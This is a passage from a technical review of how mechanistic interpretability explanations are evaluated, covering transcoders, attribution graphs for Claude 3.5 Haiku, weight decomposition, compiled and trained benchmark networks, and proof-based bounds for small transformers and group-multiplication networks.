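to the output. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $x=p$, the dot product $p\cdot x$ is 3, the feature's activation is $3-2=1$, and its output is $p$, which is exactly right. The layer's own method needs three active units for this input, and the new feature needs one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The table shows what the feature would do on its own, for the first three coordinates.

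| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| $p = (1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ |
| $0.9p = (0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ | $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ | $(0.7, 0.7, 0.7)$ |
| $(0.9, 1, 1)$ | $(0.9, 1, 1)$ | $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

In the third row, lowering the first input lowers all three outputs. The Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input, expresses this for small changes around $p$:

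$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who used the transcoder to explain the layer would wrongly conclude that the first output is 1 partly because the second and third inputs are 1. Those inputs have no effect on the first output in the layer.

A trained transcoder uses this feature alongside others. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, it kept features for the three separate coordinates but rotated them so that they stayed off at $p$. It therefore used roughly the right method for most inputs and a different one for $p$. Testing on fresh data of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because the memorised answer is correct. Olah found that such features need both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, and that the product of the two determined whether they formed.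 This layer gives $p$ no special treatment, so the memorising feature misrepresents how it works. In a language model, a memorising feature could be accurate, because language models very likely do memorise some of their training data.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 ,$$

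which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the example, the matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the memorising feature incurs a penalty of 6 at $p$, while three separate units would incur none. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer is too expensive, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, at little cost.

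With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three coordinates in $p$ stayed slightly rotated. Training can partly get around the penalty with features that have large weights and very negative biases. These features change the Jacobian a lot but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity loss.

Superposition sets a more basic limit on matching the Jacobian. Suppose the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When only that feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones left over from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce those nine, which are a by-product of superposition that a good description should leave out. He therefore wants a closer match but not a perfect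 one, and he doesn't say how to tell when it is close enough. He presents the note as preliminary.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The absolute-value layer is artificial, but simplified versions of trained transformers can fail in a similar way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to close each bracket with the right type. They appeared to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

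The team simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the few directions along which its internal vectors varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A version with eight directions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep. The original handled those strings, although its training data contained none that deep.

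The simplified vectors seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a depth is odd or even. Parity distinguishes depth 3 from depth 4 but not from depth 5. When the models made mistakes, they often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Finer distinctions account for less of the variation in the training data, so the simplification drops them first, even though the model needs them on harder strings.

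Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. When the team made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings. Anyone using it to predict the original's behaviour would have expected the original to succeed on some strings where it fails.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well in the new languages, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head that seemed to do this copying, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. These models were small, and the team simplified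 one component at a time. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gaps, but researchers would need to know which kinds of variation to include.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for two of Anthropic's language models, a small research model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

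$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k\to\ell}\, a^{k}.$$

When each layer has its own transcoder, a single concept often appears as a long chain of similar features, each amplifying the one before. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the chain with one feature. On one prompt about capital cities, using a cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path between the input and the answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

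To explain why the model produced a particular token, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original model on the prompt and froze its attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they took.
2. They replaced every MLP with the transcoder's prediction of its output.
3. They added an error term at each layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the prediction.
4. They drew an edge from each active feature $s$ to each later feature $t$, with weight $A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
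5. They removed the features and edges with the least influence on the answer. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.
6. They grouped related features by hand and gave each group a label.

The result is an attribution graph. The edges into a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its total input, so the graph also shows how much of that input is unexplained. For example, if a "Texas" feature received 3 from "Dallas" features, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from error terms, an eighth of its input would be unexplained.

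The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, so the error term is 2. A researcher then changes an earlier feature, and the MLP's output falls to 5 while the transcoder's prediction falls only to 7. The replacement model still adds the fixed error of 2, so it gives 9 instead of 5.

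### How well the replacement agrees

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also tested the replacement without error terms. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and about 21.7% for Haiku, with an average of 235.

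Each graph has two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the important features that comes from other features or the prompt rather than from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the answer, rather than starting at an error term. One graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores on the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

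These scores measure how much the graph leaves out, but not whether what it includes is correct. To test that, the team ablated features in the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence in the graph. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify the stronger interactions.

They also made the same change in both models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, the error is at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$ however the vectors are rescaled, so most of the error at that point probably comes from the direction of the resulting change, not its size. The disagreement grew over further layers, and the sizes in particular could become badly wrong. The largest transcoders reconstructed the activations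 better than smaller ones but did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, so lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

Part of the agreement in such experiments comes from how the team set them up. Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites B, and B excites C. With attention frozen, inhibiting A will usually lower B almost automatically, because the graph's direct edges come from the same fixed weights as the intervention. The informative result is whether C also falls. In their case studies, the team also usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

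In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. In one failure, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

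Other graphs fail because they take the attention pattern as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

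### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph is for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku completes the prompt with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features excited "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". In the second, direct edges linked "Dallas" to "Austin".

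Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

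This is strong evidence that Haiku internally represents the US state and that this representation can determine which capital it names. The answer came from the original model, and the team had labelled and grouped the features before they saw the results. If the "California" features had represented something unrelated, it would be hard to explain why the model gave the right capital. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) call this kind of test the best available standard for checking an explanation. But they note that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so the dependence on a substitute is "reduced and not removed".

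The swap can show that the route through Texas works, but it also doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that route, because the team pushed features well outside their normal range. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state took an even stronger push.

The direct edges from Dallas to Austin are harder to interpret, because a cross-layer transcoder can create shortcuts that the original model lacks. Suppose that in the original, A triggers B in one layer and B triggers C in the next. A cross-layer feature for A can write the effects of both B and C by itself, so one active feature replaces two steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits. The longer write-up of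 the same project finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage this rewriting. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case of this. When a prompt asked for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. So the edges from Dallas to Austin may reflect a memorised link in Haiku, or the transcoder may have skipped steps. The evidence for the Texas route is stronger, because the route appeared even though the method tends to remove intermediate steps, and the swap also supports it.

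Other researchers can now run such comparisons on models they have full access to. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have used both kinds of transcoder to reimplement attribution graphs for open models, including some from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

### Decomposing the original weights

Since 2025, some researchers have tried to avoid using a replacement model by splitting up the network's own weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed dividing all the weights into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*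 (2025) pursued the same goals with a more practical method.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix (except those that convert tokens to vectors and back) as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

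where each piece reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each piece is for a given token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The team then multiplies each piece by some $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. Pieces with an importance of 1 stay on, while pieces with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, in any combination, and the output should hardly change. During training, a search looks for the combinations that do the most damage.

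Testing all these combinations matters because switching off all the unimportant pieces is too easy a test. Someone could invent one piece for each training example, tune it to give the right output by itself, and declare all the others unimportant for that example. With the others off, this lookup table would be perfect on the training data but have no relation to how the network works. It would fail if a few of the other pieces were on. Olah's memorising feature is a small version of the same problem.

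When parts of a network are redundant, more than one explanation can still pass the test. In the two-unit network, if the weights of each unit form a separate piece, an explanation that calls only $h_1$ important passes because the output is right whether $h_2$ is on, off or partly on. An explanation that calls only $h_2$ important also passes.

The decomposition of the language model could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. When the team varied the number available over an eightfold range, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, though they counted slightly differently in these runs. Transcoders used nearly all the extra room by splitting broad features into narrower ones. The decomposition also gave better predictions than transcoders at a given sparsity when the team trained each method in its usual way. This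 advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched, although the decomposition was less sensitive to a mismatch between the training objective and the test.

With all its pieces active, the replacement model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces active, its loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had reached losses in that range after only 8 to 12% of its training.

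The decomposition is also less robust than intended, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely distort the output. After 20 steps of searching for such combinations, the KL divergence between the output and the original model's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a thorough enough search could exploit tiny interference effects that never matter in practice, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

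This affects how long an explanation has to be. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The team found a small set of 14 pieces that predicts ">" with everything else off. Removing two of these pieces from the original model cut the probability to 0.046, so the set does contain important parts of the computation. But the set failed completely when the search could turn other pieces back on. The team also built a graph to withstand such a search. It explains the prediction of ">" two tokens earlier, right after "< u", and has 162 pieces.

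The team also used the decomposition to edit the model. Several pieces were active mainly on the first character of emoticons, and the team changed the output of one to make the model complete emoticons as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The team chose this task because the relevant pieces were unusually easy to isolate.

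Because the pieces come from the original weights, the decomposition can't introduce a kind of computation that the model's architecture couldn't carry out. But the network that estimates each piece's importance is a trained approximation, and the graphs show only how strongly one piece influences another. Nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph, because it doesn't specify how the pieces combine inside the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how they combine.

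## Small networks whose mechanism is known or can be proved

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with a network whose mechanism researchers don't know, so when two methods disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. With small networks, researchers can build in the mechanism themselves and check whether a method finds it. They can also turn an explanation of an ordinary trained network into a proof that the network is right on at least some share of its inputs. If the explanation is poor, the share they can prove will be very small.

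### Compiling programs into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, which has two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position in the text separately, as an MLP does. The other selects some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

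One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", it first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, ½, ⅓, ½. Tracr translates the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, assigns them to layers in the right order, and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction.

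Anyone can now check whether an interpretability method finds the marks and the average. But unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition, so a method might work well on them and badly on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues also compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and the compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. However, compression doesn't change the rest of the structure, including any components that are entirely zero.

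### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used training to make such networks more realistic. They took a compiled program and assigned each of its components to an attention head or MLP in a new network. During training, they made the same interchange interventions in the program and the new network, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's.

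This existing technique still allows components outside the intended circuit to affect the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ and the intended circuit contains only component A. A outputs $3x+2$, B outputs $x$, C outputs $-x$, and the network adds the three. Swapping in A's activation from another input $s$ gives $3s+2$, which matches the program. But swapping in B's activation from $s$ gives $3x+2+(s-x)$, so B affects the output even though it isn't in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies when swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit changes the output.

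They made 86 networks this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. In one example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. They trained the 16 main networks until every swap on the validation data had the intended result. In networks trained with the older technique, components outside the circuit often still affected the output.

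Even here the circuit is not known perfectly. Setting components outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) changed the output in some networks, possibly because this also removes a component's constant output, which a swap leaves in place. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation.

They used the 16 networks to compare five ways of searching for circuits:

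- ACDC removes connections and checks how much the output changes.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while keeping its performance. One version masks components and another masks connections.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. A more careful version, with integrated gradients, takes the gradient at several points between two inputs.

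The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. ACDC scored significantly higher than every other method except attribution patching with integrated gradients, and the difference between those two was not significant. The p-value for ACDC against subnetwork probing on components was about 0.0004, and a random ACDC score would be higher than a random score from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand, these two methods performed about equally well.

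Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. This may explain why plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, did badly. It also weakens their claim that the benchmark is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. A method that fails because of tiny gradients could do better on a network with larger ones. More importantly, each of these networks runs a single small algorithm, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a model that does thousands of things at once. The team left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

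### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with public leaderboards. It tests four language models of up to 8 billion parameters on the indirect object task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One track is for methods that find circuits, and the other is for methods that find where a model stores a particular variable. Only one part of the circuit track has a known correct answer. It uses a small network that the team trained, following InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task.

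For the language models, the circuit track measures faithfulness. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, $m(N)$ that of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of a model with everything ablated, then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

A method has to supply circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness,

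$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert \, dk ,$$

so 0 is best. This avoids having to pick one circuit size, but it still measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and not whether it is the right circuit.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
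| Attribution patching, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching every connection separately had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the network with the known circuit. These results come from different networks, so they don't prove that wrong circuits get high faithfulness scores. Mueller and colleagues also ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow. Still, the disagreement is large enough to be concerning. Swapped activations, for instance, do much better than averages on GPT-2 but slightly worse on the network with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the GPT-2 result because the faithfulness test itself uses swapped activations.

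The variable track has no known correct answers. Its organisers propose an algorithm and, for most tasks, score methods by interchange intervention accuracy. For two-digit addition, they proposed that the model stores whether to carry a one. The sum $17+25$ needs a carry and $30+47$ doesn't, so copying that variable from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The best method matched this prediction only 65% of the time in Llama 3.1, even in its best layer, and the results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The methods may have failed, or, as Mueller and colleagues say is possible, these models may have no such variable. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because the models' true mechanism is unknown.

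The track is more informative where some methods succeed. On the easier science questions, the team looked for a variable in Gemma 2 that holds the position of the right answer. In the best layer, distributed alignment search matched 88% of predictions, compared with 80% for a selection of ordinary neurons and 70% for a selection of sparse autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

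*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. Combining several methods helped find circuits, and nonlinear maps substantially improved scores on the variable track. The improvement from nonlinear maps is hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The benchmark's hidden test set offers some protection, since for the indirect object task it contains names and objects that aren't in the public data.

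### Published explanations as an answer key

These benchmarks mainly test whether a method can find where a computation happens. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), hardly anyone has benchmarked the next step, explaining what each part of a circuit does. Researchers' published explanations are the obvious answer key for such a benchmark.

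Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 (2025). The agent received the components of a known circuit and studied them one at a time. It read attention patterns, patched activations, checked which tokens a component promoted, and wrote new prompts to test its hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then tried to match each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. On six circuits from earlier papers, the agent looked competitive with the human researchers, as did a simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and answered in a single step.

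The team then examined the cases where the agent and the papers disagreed. One paper had called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. In another circuit, several heads that were supposed to fetch the contents of a box did not do so consistently. An agent that described these heads correctly would have lost marks for disagreeing with the papers.

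Agreement with the published explanation was also suspect, because Claude could have memorised it. When the team asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each one did. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Nothing in the agent's ordinary work revealed the memorisation. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and gave imperfect answers. For a less famous circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without any data.

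The team tested whether the agent used its experimental results at all by mixing them with shuffled copies. Performance fell sharply once the shuffled part exceeded 70%, so memory can't fully explain the agent's performance. Below that level, performance hardly changed, either because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They measured the change in output for every pair of heads in a circuit and scored groupings from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.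 In another circuit, even the published groups scored only 0.02. The check tests only the grouping, so a group of perfectly interchangeable heads could still have the wrong label.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can use proofs to test an explanation directly against a network's weights, so they don't need to know the correct mechanism beforehand. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

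In these networks, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 37, the 40 gets about 93% of the attention. If the other three are all 39, it gets only about 53%.

A proof here is a computation on the weights that outputs a number $b$, together with an argument that $b$ cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. Proving a bound of 0% takes no work, while running the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs gives the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it gives a good bound with much less computation than running every input.

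| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof, which relies on a property of this architecture, takes about four million times less work than the first. For example, the network must be right on the input $(5, 40, 12, 7)$ if it is right on every input that keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, and fills the remaining places using only one other number from the list. The third proof needs the full explanation of how the head works.

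The table that determines attention shows why a faithful explanation permits a shorter proof. It has $64 \times 64$ entries, one for each combination of the last number and the number that the head might attend to. According to the explanation, the last number makes no difference, so all 64 rows should be the same and a proof can use one row in place of 4,096 entries. The real rows differ slightly, so the prover has to find a limit on the differences and assume that they always do as much harm as possible. If the explanation is nearly right, the limit is small and the bound stays good, but if it is badly wrong, the prover must accept a poor bound or check the rows one by one, which makes the proof longer.

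In these networks, the pattern that the explanation describes is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table. Where this ratio was higher, the bounds tended to be tighter, even among proofs of the same length. The relationship is loose, since the ratio accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bound even for the type of proof where the relationship was clearest.

Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". The proof gives the unexplained parts the worst values they could take instead of replacing them with an average. This can reveal flaws in an explanation that passes ordinary ablation. In the earlier network where either of two units can turn the output on, the explanation "only $h_1$ matters" passes when $h_2$ is set to 0. A pessimal ablation would set $h_2$ to 1 when the input is 0, which makes the output wrong, so this explanation guarantees only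 50% accuracy. An explanation that includes both units guarantees 100%.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies, and the bound depends heavily on the details. The third proof in the table raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with one algebraic trick, which separates a quantity into its average and its deviations before assuming the worst case. A low bound may therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the prover was not clever enough.

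### Two explanations of group multiplication

Proofs of this kind have helped with one of the clearest disputes in the field, in which two teams studied the same task with the same architecture and gave different explanations. A network with a single hidden layer receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements, combined in this way, form a mathematical group called $S_5$.

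Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, provides ways to assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

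$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

Adding hours on a clock works the same way. Let $\rho(a)$ be a rotation by $30a$ degrees. The score for answer $c$ is then $2\cos(30^\circ(a+b-c))$. For 9 o'clock plus 5 hours, the answer 2 scores $2\cos 360^\circ = 2$, while the answer 3 scores about 1.73.

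The evidence looked strong because two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the main network's outputs, and keeping only that part of the output reduced the test loss by 70%. The input lookup tables also consisted almost entirely of entries from those matrices.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup and found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proposed that each neuron sorts rearrangements into a few classes, called cosets, and uses these to rule out answers.

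Take a neuron that helps to decide whether the combined rearrangement moves object 5 to place 1. The rearrangement that acts first moves object 5 to some place $i$. The one that acts second moves whatever is in some place $j$ to place 1. Object 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when $i=j$. In one of their examples, the neuron receives these two numbers and adds them:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
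| Contribution of $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

They cancel only when $i=j$, so a nonzero total rules this outcome out. ReLU turns negative totals into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the larger group $S_6$, and more than 99% of the neurons showed at least some of this sorting. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the need for the second neuron, reduced the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account gives no reason to expect that improvement. They also showed that outputs based on counting shared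 cosets would correlate with the traces that Chughtai and colleagues had measured, so the earlier evidence fitted both accounts.

### What the bounds settled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn explanations of these networks into proofs. (This is not the Wu of the dispute over distributed alignment search.) They first found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The most common matrices for $S_5$ move five evenly spaced points on a four-dimensional sphere onto one another, much as turning a square by 90 degrees moves its corners onto corners. In the networks that fit their account, there is a neuron, or a small group of them, for each pair of points $b$ and $b'$. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the score of answer $z$ is a sum of terms like

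$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\,\big],$$

where $a$ is now a fixed vector. Because $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ only rearrange the points, relabelling the points moves $x$ and $y$ out of the ReLU:

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,a^{\top}(b-b')\,\big].$$

The score now depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the same for the right answer whatever the inputs are. The gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so running an idealised network once checks them all. The proof limits how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the gap is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair, but if the difference could be 6, the pair doesn't count towards the bound.

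Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and compared the bounds.

| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported alongside the others |
| Sets of points, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Sets of points, the 55% of networks that fit on inspection | 91.7% | |

The bound averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. It was at least 95% for 45 networks. The team examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The 91.7% figure slightly overstates the result, because the team worked out these exceptions after seeing where the proof failed.

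The coset explanation got 0% in every case because many different weights would produce the right cancellations. Some of those weights would also make the neuron's total close to zero for wrong answers, and the proof has to cover the worst case. The comparison tests the coset explanation but does not separately test the matrix explanation. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound from either earlier explanation alone. They object that Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step, where the multiplication was supposed to happen, as a black box.

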